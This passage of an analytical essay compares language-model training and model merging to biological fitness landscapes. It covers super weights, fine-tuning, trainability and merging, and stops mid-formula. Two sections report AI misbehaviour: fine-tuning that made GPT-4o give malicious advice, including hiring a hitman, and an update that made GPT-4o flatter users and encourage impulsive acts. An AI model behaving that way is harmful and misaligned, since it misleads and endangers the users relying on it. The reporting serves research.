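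They also measured how often random changes improve a trained model, altering Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights 1,000 times each with σ at 0.005. Most changes lowered the small models' scores on reasoning tasks, so these models seemed to sit on peaks. The share of changes that helped rose steadily with model size, and on some tasks most changes helped. Fisher's model can't produce that last result, because in it a random change helps at most half the time. The language model must instead start in a dip, with higher ground in most directions. It can be in a dip for one task because its original training reduced its average error over all kinds of text.

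Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern with a small network that continues curves. When they trained it only on straight lines, it continued lines almost perfectly and random changes could not improve it. When they also trained it on waves, steps and other shapes, random changes produced a wide variety of continuations, some of which fitted a given line better than the unchanged network's did. Random changes had hardly any effect on an untrained network. The result for the network trained only on lines may explain why Kiss and colleagues found such flat surroundings for their image classifiers, which they had also trained on exactly the task they tested.

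Many of the gains in language models come from changes in how answers are written rather than from correcting mistakes. On 1,319 school mathematics questions, the vote among copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model was right 86.7 per cent of the time. On 19.0 per cent of the questions, the original model had written the right answer in a form that the marking program rejected. On 12.3 per cent, the copies corrected a real mistake.

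The improved copies are also specialists. Gan and Isola tried 500 random changes on seven tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chemistry and story writing, and the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. This pattern was stronger in larger models. Such trade-offs violate Lewontin's quasi-independence. Selection for arithmetic alone would find many improvements near a large model, but far fewer random changes are likely to improve a general-purpose model overall, because it competes on many tasks at once.

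### Weights that a model cannot do without

A model often still works after noise is added to all its weights, but removing a single weight can ruin it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B to zero. The model's average score on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they kept that weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, the average score fell by less than one point.

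The weight the researchers deleted, which they call a super weight, is in an early layer and turns a fairly large number into an enormous one. Later layers carry this number through the rest of the network, where it helps keep the probability of common words like "the" low. After the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81 per cent. Without the super weight, the model's most likely next word is "the", at 9 per cent. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model.

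Smaller changes to a super weight have much less effect than deleting it. When Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by various factors up to 3, some increases improved accuracy slightly. Deleting a weight changes it by 100 per cent, whereas noise with a σ of 0.005 changes a large weight by only a small fraction. This helps explain why so many of Gan and Isola's copies still worked, and it suggests that the landscape around a super weight is steep but has no cliff close to the trained model.

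Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletions in ten models. In five, they deleted weights that earlier work had located by tracing the enormous numbers, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude (4,400-fold in OLMo-7B). In the other five, they deleted the largest weights, which had no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or choosing weights by size may have missed them, since a super weight need not be the largest.

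Fine-tuning only the weights that matter most can make a model worse. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on a four-option science test fell from 61 per cent to 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the layers where most of the large ones lie instead raised accuracy from 61 per cent to 64 per cent. Models with several experts can have a similar weakness because, according to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, a very small number of the experts are pivotal.

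If six of a model's 7 billion weights are super weights, a randomly deleted weight will be a super weight about once in a billion tries. Super weights therefore have almost no effect on the average smoothness of the landscape. They matter more when developers compress a model by rounding its weights, which changes nearly all of them at once. Yu and colleagues found that even a crude rounding method worked much better if they preserved the super weight.

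### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights almost unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this kind of training and found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. The figure was 86 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged. Some of the weights may stay the same under reinforcement learning because computers store only two or three significant digits of each weight, so a very small update can be lost in rounding.

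The weights that do move are not a random selection. Two runs that differed only in their random seed changed sets of weights that overlapped by about 60 per cent, compared with the 37 per cent expected by chance. When Mukherjee and colleagues started again and trained only the weights that had moved the first time, they ended up with almost the same model.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter with only 13 adjustable numbers, 26 bytes in all. With it, a Qwen2.5 model of 8 billion weights scored 91 per cent on the school mathematics test that Gan and Isola used. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do as well. The rules of arithmetic could not fit in 26 bytes, so the model must already have had the ability. By Gan and Isola's count, a smaller Qwen2.5 model could answer about three-quarters of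 the questions correctly before any further training, ignoring the format of its answers. A tiny change can greatly affect a test score because years of other people's work and a very long first training have prepared the model to respond to it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of fine-tuning can also bring out unwanted behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, but it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned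 in this way, compared with none of the original model's. After the same fine-tuning, the figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained models on secure code, or when they used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Changing the requests slightly, while keeping the same answers, determined whether the training affected the model's behaviour elsewhere.

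Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, offer an explanation. They looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after training on bad advice. One of the most important is normally strongest in text spoken by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern artificially in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models improved their answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used the same approach in four open models, and strengthening a single pattern made as many as 62 per cent of answers misaligned.

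Training a model on examples of bad advice can reduce its error on them either by teaching it thousands of particular bad answers or by strengthening one existing pattern that makes bad answers of every kind more likely. The second way probably takes a much smaller change to the weights. Strengthening one pattern that affects many answers is closely parallel to pleiotropy in biology, where one gene affects many traits.

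The effect is broad, but there is less evidence that it is sudden. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model every ten training steps, and the probability it gave to misaligned choices rose steadily after about 40 steps. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad examples in the training data. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code. The internal pattern had already strengthened noticeably at 5 per cent, when the answers still looked normal, so the model changed gradually inside before its visible behaviour crossed a threshold.

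The main evidence for a sudden change comes from very small adapters. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one adapter attached to a single table of weights. In such an adapter, the change to each weight is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so the adapter needs only 10,000 numbers for a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. They reported a sharp transition during training, when the adapter's direction turned abruptly.

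In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced the misalignment. The adapter did turn abruptly about 200 steps into the first phase, but not in the later phases, and across the whole experiment such turns did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

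Their work also casts doubt on how easily the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues had restored GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. In Rao and colleagues' first runs, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to be enough, and later risky advice hardly affected the model. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, which nobody had intended. When they matched the lengths, the quick recovery largely disappeared, and the model became misaligned again when they retrained it on risky advice.

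The usual way of counting misaligned answers can make the onset of misalignment look more sudden than it is. A second model gives each answer an alignment score from 0 to 100, and researchers often count a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. Suppose the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. As the average falls steadily from 60 to 40 to 20, the share below 30 rises from 0.1 to 16 to 84 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rates depend on such cut-offs, though the ranking of models hardly does.

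Still, the change is large however it is measured. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model of 70 billion weights on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 41 per cent and lowered the average score from 98.7 to 45.2. The change may also be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varies from question to question, and that activity inside the model before the narrow training helps to predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards.

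Emergent misalignment is therefore clearer evidence against quasi-independence than against continuity. A little more training can change the behaviour a lot, but mostly by degrees. It is dangerous because a developer who changes how a model writes code may also change the advice it gives people about their marriages.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Companies also retrain their products a little at a time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company often tests many minor adjustments to GPT-4o's training separately, then combines them into one update. The update it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

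The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that together they may have caused the flattery, which would be a case of epistasis.

The flattery could have come from the rewards used in training, which determine which answers become more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose that the main reward takes 2.5 points off a flattering answer, and that each of three changes adds 1 point. With one or two of the changes, the answer still loses points, so training discourages flattery. With all three it gains half a point, so training encourages flattery, even though the third change adds no more points than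 the first two did.

However, OpenAI's account does not establish that this happened. The company had no specific test for flattery before the release, so a change could have looked beneficial while making the model more flattering. The combined update also did well in most of the tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. If the tests missed the fault in the whole update, they can't show that its parts were free of it. Each change may have independently added a little flattery until there was enough for people to object.

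To tell these possibilities apart, OpenAI would need to train a model with each combination of the changes and measure how much each model flatters users. Three changes would require eight models, including one with none of the changes. OpenAI reports no such comparison. Even if the changes' effects on flattery simply added up, there could still be epistasis in fitness, because users may enjoy a little flattery and dislike a lot of it.

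The response to the update was abrupt in one sense, because OpenAI had expected a "fairly subtle update" and removed it within days. But some of its expert testers had thought before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because users in the trial were positive, so a process that selected models only by users' first impressions would have kept this one.

### Neighbouring designs and training settings

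Mapping the landscape of designs in detail takes so much computing that researchers can do it only for small networks. For architecture search, the automated search for good network layouts, they have trained and scored every design in a large family of image classifiers. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) analyses one such collection, NASBench-101, and counts 5,908 peaks among its 359,000 designs. Some of these peaks may be due to luck, because accuracy varies a little between training runs and a design needs only a tiny lead over its neighbours to count as a peak.

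The correlation between the accuracies of neighbouring designs is 0.65, roughly the same as in an NK landscape with 20 genes and K = 6. The collection is therefore far from both a completely smooth landscape and a completely random one. A design's score is a fairly good guide to its neighbours' scores, but a developer who changes one thing at a time and accepts only improvements could easily stop at one of the lower peaks.

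As with O'Connor's two landscapes, the average does not show how much the effect of a small change varies. *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)* (2025) compares designs from another collection, NAS-Bench-201, that differ in a single operation. Changing one operation usually makes little difference to accuracy near the most accurate designs, but it can make a large difference among mediocre and poor ones. The pattern is similar in samples from DARTS, a family of about 10¹⁸ designs, which is too many to test in full. Commercial developers usually start from designs that already work well, so they may be on the smoother part of the landscape, although these experiments use small classifiers, not language models.

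Training settings can have far more abrupt effects. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each training step moves the weights. In a network with one weight, w, and a loss of w²/2, each step multiplies w by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 1.99, w overshoots its ideal value of zero at every step but still shrinks to about 0.004 per cent of its starting value after 1,000 steps. Raising η by about 1 per cent, to 2.01, makes w grow about 21,000-fold over the same number of steps, so training fails completely.

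The boundary in this example is a single point, so it is easy to stay on the right side of it, but in a real network the boundary can be much more complicated. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped which combinations of settings let a small network train and which made it fail. In every condition he tried, the boundary between them was fractal, meaning that it keeps showing new detail the closer one looks.

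The network had only 16 hidden neurons. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which extends the question to Transformers, gives the dimension of Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries as between 1.17 and 1.98. A smooth line has a dimension of 1 and a filled area 2. If a developer can control two settings only to within a margin ε, the share of combinations whose outcome is uncertain is roughly proportional to ε^(2 − D), where D is the boundary's dimension. Controlling the settings ten times as precisely would cut that share tenfold if the boundary were a smooth line. At a dimension of 1.55, which Sohl-Dickstein found in one experiment, it would cut it only about threefold, and at 1.98 by less than 5 per cent.

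Such a boundary can arise without a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) found one after adding ripples to a simple loss function, once the ripples were rough enough that the loss no longer curved upwards everywhere.

These failures have little effect on which models users see, because a developer can usually recognise a failed run and stop it. They are more like embryos that die early than like unfit adults. But they make experiments more expensive, and a good recipe may fail if someone changes it slightly. Sohl-Dickstein also cites evidence that the final loss can depend chaotically on the settings even when training succeeds. The landscape could still be fairly smooth if these unpredictable differences are small.

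### How to measure a small change

Distance in weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. Gan and Isola's noise moves a model with 7 billion weights by about 420 (0.005 times the square root of 7 billion), and the model often still works. Deleting a super weight moves the model only by the size of that one weight, a tiny fraction of 420, but can destroy the model. Reordering a network's neurons can move it a long way without affecting its behaviour. OpenAI's first remedy for the flattering update changed the model's behaviour without changing any weights, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

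The direction of a change usually matters more than its size. Light random noise is often safe because most directions have little effect on any one task. Replacing one operation in a good design also seems fairly safe, as does fine-tuning on examples of behaviour that the developer would welcome everywhere. Fine-tuning is riskier when the examples strengthen a pattern that influences many other kinds of answer. It is also risky to delete or round weights without checking for super weights, to train near the boundary of failure, or to combine changes that were only tested separately.

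A measure based on behaviour avoids some of these problems. Qiu and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each next word. For a choice between two words, it has the same formula as the lost growth of a lineage in Lo and Zhao's model, where p is the new model's probability for one word and f is the old model's. When Qiu and colleagues trained a Qwen model to give shorter answers, their evolution strategy reached a reward of 0.89 with a divergence of 0.27. Reinforcement learning reached 0.91 in its best runs, but with a divergence of 1.59. When reinforcement learning included little or no penalty for divergence, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols.

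But the divergence depends on which prompts one tests. Someone who compared Betley and colleagues' models only on programming requests would have missed the malicious advice. It would also be circular to call a change small only when behaviour changes little, because the first link between weights and success, from weights to behaviour, would then be smooth by definition.

Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith advise that distance should reflect how one variant actually gives rise to another. This suggests that a better measure is how much a developer has to do to get from one model to the next. By this standard, fine-tuning on 6,000 examples and adding one reward to an existing recipe are both small steps, even if the fine-tuning changes most of the weights. Developers take steps like these all the time, but almost nobody deletes a super weight except by accident. We can therefore learn more about AI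 models' fitness landscape from the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning than from the far more dramatic damage caused by losing a single weight.

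## Whether merging models works like biological recombination

Developers can also merge two models by combining their weights into one set, without training from scratch. Sexual reproduction similarly combines the genes of two parents, and how fit the offspring are depends on the landscape. On an NK landscape with K = 0, offspring that take each gene at random from either parent are on average as fit as the average of their parents, and some are fitter than both. On a completely random landscape, offspring that differ from both parents are on average no fitter than a random genome, however fit the parents are. Merging therefore tests whether changes that worked in one model still work alongside changes from another.

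### From averaging to settling conflicts

The simplest method sets each weight to the average of its values in the parents. *Model soups* (2022) applied it to copies of one model that researchers had fine-tuned separately. Developers would normally keep the copy that did best on held-out examples and discard the rest. Averaging several copies often produced a better model that took no more compute to run.

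Task arithmetic, which dates from 2023, works with differences. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's leaves only what the fine-tuning changed, and a developer can add this difference to another model with the same base. In the notation of Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, slightly simplified, the merged weights are

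W = W₀ + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

where W₀ is the base model, Δᵢ is the difference between fine-tuned model i and the base, and λ sets how strongly the differences count. If λ is 1/n, this is plain averaging.

A third method, TIES, deals with conflicts between the models' changes. It first discards the smallest changes in each model. Then, for each weight, it keeps only the increases or only the decreases, whichever are larger in total, and averages them.

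For example, suppose a base model has three weights, all equal to 1, and developers fine-tune one copy for mathematics and another for programming.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the mathematics model | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Change in the programming model | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Merged by plain averaging | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Merged by task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
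| Merged by TIES | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The two models changed the first weight in the same direction and the second in opposite directions. Averaging leaves the second weight close to its original value, which may suit neither skill, while TIES keeps the mathematics model's full change and drops the other model's. Only the mathematics model changed the third weight. Averaging halves that change, and the other two methods keep all of it.

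Separately trained networks usually have their neurons in different orders, so nearly all merges combine descendants of one base model, much as animals breed within a species. Merging may sometimes work without a shared base. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) cuts models of different sizes down to a common shape before averaging them. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this raised the score of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 64 to 73 per cent, while adding random noise of similar size raised it only to 66.

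### Blending and dilution

Plain averaging of n models divides any change that only one of them has by n. Sexual reproduction avoids this dilution because each gene passes to an offspring whole or not at all. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares averaging to blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867, Fleeming Jenkin objected that blending would halve any rare advantage at every cross, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten generations, a problem that troubled Darwin.

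Dilution can make a merged model worse than its better parent even without epistasis. If one parent scores 80 on mathematics and the other 40, and the score changes in proportion to the weights, the model made by averaging their weights will score 60. A valley lies between the parents only if the merged model scores lower than both, but any score other than 60 means that the effects don't simply add up. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, call the merged model's score minus the average of its parents' scores the merge gain. This measure is much like the loss barrier with its sign reversed.

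Gilestro trained three adapters for a small Qwen model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. Across all three tasks, merged models answered 65 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the best single specialist. Biologists call the corresponding benefit of sex the Fisher-Muller effect. Sex can bring together in one offspring useful mutations that arose in different individuals and could otherwise only compete. On harder tasks, with a larger model, averaging the adapters did no better than the best specialist, at 41 per cent, while sending each question to the specialist trained for it scored 50 per cent. The specialists' skills were therefore still useful together, but some were lost when averaging reduced each adapter to a third of its strength.

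Skills that the base model almost has are the most likely to survive merging. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, trained a separate adapter for each of several hundred factual questions that a Llama model had answered wrongly, then merged each adapter with random sets of others. A correction was more likely to survive if the base model had already scored the right answer almost as high as the best wrong one. For example, if training adds 6 points to the right answer's relative score, an answer that starts 1 point behind ends 5 ahead, and one that starts 4 behind ends 2 ahead. Averaging with one unrelated adapter would halve the gain to 3 points, leaving the first answer 2 ahead but the second 1 behind. The most durable corrections survived every merge, which suggests that they interacted little with the other adapters.

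### How often random merges fail

Hitit and colleagues measured how well merging works when nobody picks promising parents. For each of four language models, they took 12 public fine-tuned versions, merged random sets of them, and averaged the scores on 16 tests. With task arithmetic, about half of the 60 random pairs scored below their base model. But the pairs were only 0.02 points below it on average, while the individual fine-tuned versions were 1.1 points below. They set λ to 1, so each merged model contains both parents' changes at full strength. If the effects of those changes added up, the pairs would have been about 2.2 points below the base model on average, so the changes did much less harm together than separately.

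Merging more models worked better. Of the groups of four, 88 per cent beat the base model, and so did every group of six or more. Merging all twelve, however, gained only about one point. According to *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), most of the benefit comes from the first few models, and the gains shrink roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of models.

One would expect the 1/k pattern if averaging mainly removes noise. If every fine-tuned model has the same useful change plus its own harmful random one, averaging k models keeps the useful change and shrinks the random one to 1/√k of its size. Near a smooth minimum, loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so the harm falls to 1/k. Averaging two models removes half the harm, and averaging four removes three-quarters. This benefit comes from blending, so offspring that inherit whole genes from two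 parents don't get it.

Hitit and colleagues also report that 52 per cent of pairs beat the best fine-tuned version of their base model. That figure is unreliable, because the same table lists 75 per cent of one Qwen model's individual versions as beating the best of those versions, which is impossible.

Merging looks much worse when judged by whether specialists keep their skills. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged each of 25 random groups of eight adapters. In two-thirds of the groups, at least one skill lost more than 30 per cent of its original score. Only one group kept every skill within 10 per cent of its original score. This doesn't contradict the results of Hitit and colleagues, who compared average scores on general tests and did not check whether each specialist's skill survived.

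Some of the losses are too large to be explained by dilution alone. Cao and colleagues merged eight versions of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, each fine-tuned for one language task. Accuracy on sentiment fell only from 96 to 94.5 per cent, but accuracy on a task about what pronouns refer to fell from 79 to 20 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on that task, so the merged model mostly gave the opposite of the right answer. Perhaps the other tasks had taught it to use the two labels the other way round. The losses depended much more on which tasks were chosen than on which of five merging methods was used.

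Geometry also makes many models harder to merge than two. If two models' internal representations of the same input are a distance Δ apart, a compromise can be within Δ/2 of both. If eight models' representations are all Δ apart, the best compromise is 0.66Δ from each. Cao and colleagues' general limit for the squared distance in d dimensions is Δ²d/(2(d + 1)), which approaches Δ²/2 as the numbers of models and dimensions grow.

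### Distance and disagreement

Some merges severely damage the model. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested 22 merges from four model families. Seven scored more than 10 points below the base model or could no longer predict ordinary text. The other 15 scored no more than a point below the base model, with none in between.

Lee and colleagues chose some pairs to test predictions of failure, so seven out of 22 is not a general failure rate. "Harmless" is also a low standard, since only four of the fifteen harmless merges gained more than a point over their base model. Before averaging, they usually shrink every model's difference from the base model to the size of the smallest one, and then they shrink the average again. Merging a mathematics and a programming specialist this way cut the average score from 68.0 to 49.5.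 Adding a third model, which had apparently changed much less, made the merge harmless, but mainly because the other two differences then shrank to match.

The most revealing failure came from merging two very similar models, a programming model and a version of it trained to follow instructions. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the merged model lies about halfway between the base model and these two parents. It scored 39.3, while the base model scored 68.1 and the programming model 64.8. The parents hardly conflicted with each other, so the valley of low scores probably lies between them and the base model. Merging models that share a base can therefore still fail if later training has moved them far from it.

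Lee and colleagues also deliberately moved a pair of models across this boundary. They trained one small Qwen model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. After each had trained on a billion words and word fragments, the two merged harmlessly. After training on up to a billion more at five times the learning rate, each model was better at its own subject, but merging them cut the score from 56.1 to 35.8. They had predicted this from how much the two sets of weight changes differed. They had predicted 14 outcomes and were right about 12.

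But longer training doesn't always make merging harder. It did in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), where training language specialists eight times as long raised their own accuracy from 78.2 to 81.9 per cent but lowered the accuracy of the merged models by at least 2.4 points. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained adapters for up to five times as long as was best for each specialist. Plain averages of the longest-trained adapters lost 14 to 23 points, but TIES worked best with adapters trained past their individual best point. The loss barrier between adapters stayed below 0.35 even after the longest training. So most of the damage from averaging in this experiment seems to come from noise and conflicts that TIES can filter out, not from a deep valley.

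Gilestro tested separately how distance and disagreement between two networks affect merging. He started pairs of small image classifiers from the same trained network and trained them on contradictory labels for some of the pictures. As the share of contradictory labels rose, the accuracy of the merged network fell from 97 to 3 per cent. He then trained other pairs apart, without contradictory labels, for up to 6.4 times as long as the original network had been trained. Each network lost the ability to classify images that the other could classify and scored about 50 per cent, but averaging the two produced a network that scored 95.5 per cent.

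Across 39 pairs of language-model adapters, merging tended to do more damage when the parents gave different answers more often (a rank correlation of 0.45), while the distance between their weight changes did not predict the damage. This is only partly comparable to crossing separate species. Species can become unable to interbreed because genes that work well in each fail together. Gilestro found no such incompatibility unless he taught the parents contradictory answers, and no single model can give both answers to the same question.

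Gilestro reaches the opposite conclusion about distance from Lee and colleagues, probably because they merged models at different distances from the base. Gilestro's language models differ from their base only by small adapters, while Lee and colleagues' failures mostly involve models with extensive further training. Close to a base model, the landscape seems smooth enough that the main dangers are dilution and contradictory learned behaviours. Further away, valleys appear even between models that were not trained to behave in contradictory ways.

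### Selection among merges

People who merge models usually try several recipes and keep the best. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), by the company Sakana AI, describes a way to automate this search, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2025. The method leaves the parent models unchanged and evolves the recipe for combining them. The recipe sets how strongly to mix the parents at each layer and the order in which to run their layers. Each round starts from the best recipes of the previous round.

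A recipe for merging models has far fewer parts than a model, and two parents with 32 layers might need only 32 mixing numbers. If the landscape of recipes is smooth, then by Fisher's formula a random step of a tenth of the distance to the best recipe has a 39 per cent chance of improving the recipe. Evolution can work here because developers have reduced the problem to a few choices and good parents already exist.

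Later methods make the search more like biological evolution or reduce the computing it needs. A recipe mixes different parts of the models in different proportions. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) also evolves the boundaries between these parts, which are a little like the points where chromosomes break and rejoin, and rewards diversity among the models. *Darwin Family* (2026) first uses a test that needs little computing to discard recipes that would produce broken models, and builds only a few of the rest. This saves a great deal of computing, because evolutionary methods have to evaluate many candidates (*Model Merging*, 2026).

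The best of many merges may also owe part of its score to luck. One development run in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) combined two models in proportions of 25 to 75, and the result solved 12 of 50 tasks. At 30 to 70, it solved only 5. The landscape may be that jagged, but chance could explain much of the difference. Suppose ten merges are equally good and each has a 16 per cent chance of solving any task, independently of the others. They would solve 8 of 50 tasks on average, but the best of the ten would typically solve about 12. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards. This shows that some merges are good, but not what share of them are, because hardly anyone submits the failures.

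Hu and colleagues started with three fine-tuned Mistral models and repeatedly merged the best models so far. Only two of the 11 merges set a new record. The best average score rose from 66.3 to 68.7 in two generations and then stopped rising, because the leading models had become so alike that merging them changed little. They compare this to inbreeding. When they also merged the best model with a more distant relative, the score reached 69.1 by the fifth generation. That is only 0.4 points higher, and they chose models using the same tests that they report. Among public merges, more distant parents tended to produce larger changes in score, but distance predicted less well whether the score would rise or fall.

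Repeated merging can undo earlier progress. Gilestro had three lines of a Qwen model learn one new skill per generation for six generations. Lines that never merged finished at 80 per cent accuracy. Lines that had to merge with each other in every generation reached 65 per cent and then collapsed to 27 per cent. Letting a line keep the unmerged parent whenever that parent scored better prevented the collapse, but final accuracy was 79 per cent, no better than without merging. Merging did help in the early generations, when the lines still had different skills to combine.

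### Merging in released models

Companies use merging in the models they release, but often only to average a model with slightly earlier versions of itself. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model that averages the last six saved versions from a single training run, with more weight on the latest, and reports that such averages are consistently better than any single version. The final base model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, is also an average of this kind, and *MergeMix* (2026) averages the top 16 versions.

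These averages remove noise from training, so they support the view that the landscape around a trained model is smooth, but they don't combine separate lines of descent. *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training*, by Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, found that the benefit of averaging shrinks sharply when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, because the saved versions then differ less. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports trying many such averages, finding none that was better across the board, and keeping an unmerged version.

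Some developers do merge different specialist models. Lee and colleagues cite *Command A* (2025), by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere, as a production example. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) averages two parents from the same lineage, after checking that their corresponding parts match. If the match is weak or unclear, the developers abandon the merge.

Several recent reports describe a different way to combine specialists. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that merging often has a "see-saw effect", in which improving one skill makes another worse. Its developers instead use a form of distillation. They train a new model, the student, on its own answers, using a specialist in each subject to calculate how likely that specialist would have been to choose each word. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines twelve specialists in this way, and *Motif 3* (2026) combines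 seven. The student learns the specialists' behaviour without inheriting their weights, so the process is closer to teaching than to sexual reproduction.

Distillation also lets developers adjust the student's weights until the skills work together, instead of relying on an average. It takes much more computation than merging, and the extra benefit may be modest, since *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that merging weights recovers most of the gains. Developers can also combine the two methods. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merges the specialists to give the student a better starting point, then trains it further by distillation.

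## Whether capabilities arrive gradually or in jumps

Most reports of sudden new abilities come from comparing very different models, such as a small model with one ten times its size, or one product generation with the next. Others come from comparing a network early in training with the same network many thousands of steps later. Continuity concerns short distances on the landscape, so only a jump after a small update tests it directly. Researchers have published far more measurements of jumps across larger distances, and these still help show where an abrupt change can arise in the chain from weights to success.

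### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The loss of language models falls smoothly and predictably with more training computation, over more than seven orders of magnitude. On some tests, however, models did no better than guessing across a wide range of sizes and then did much better. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost no simple arithmetic right until they had 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10²² operations of training. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion weights and 10²³ operations. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, but Google's PaLM succeeded with 540 billion weights.

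The PaLM result compares a model of 62 billion weights with one of 540 billion, trained with about ten times the computation. The published graph would look the same whether the score rose steadily or jumped between those two sizes.

Size also determined whether other changes helped. In one family of models, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, and it helped only when training reached around 10²³ operations. This is epistasis, but it creates no fitness valley, because a developer can improve the model first by enlarging it and then by fine-tuning it. Wei and colleagues add that other researchers soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design, so the threshold was not fixed.

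### What all-or-nothing scoring does

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent. If the task earns credit only when every step is right, the chance of success is

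p^L

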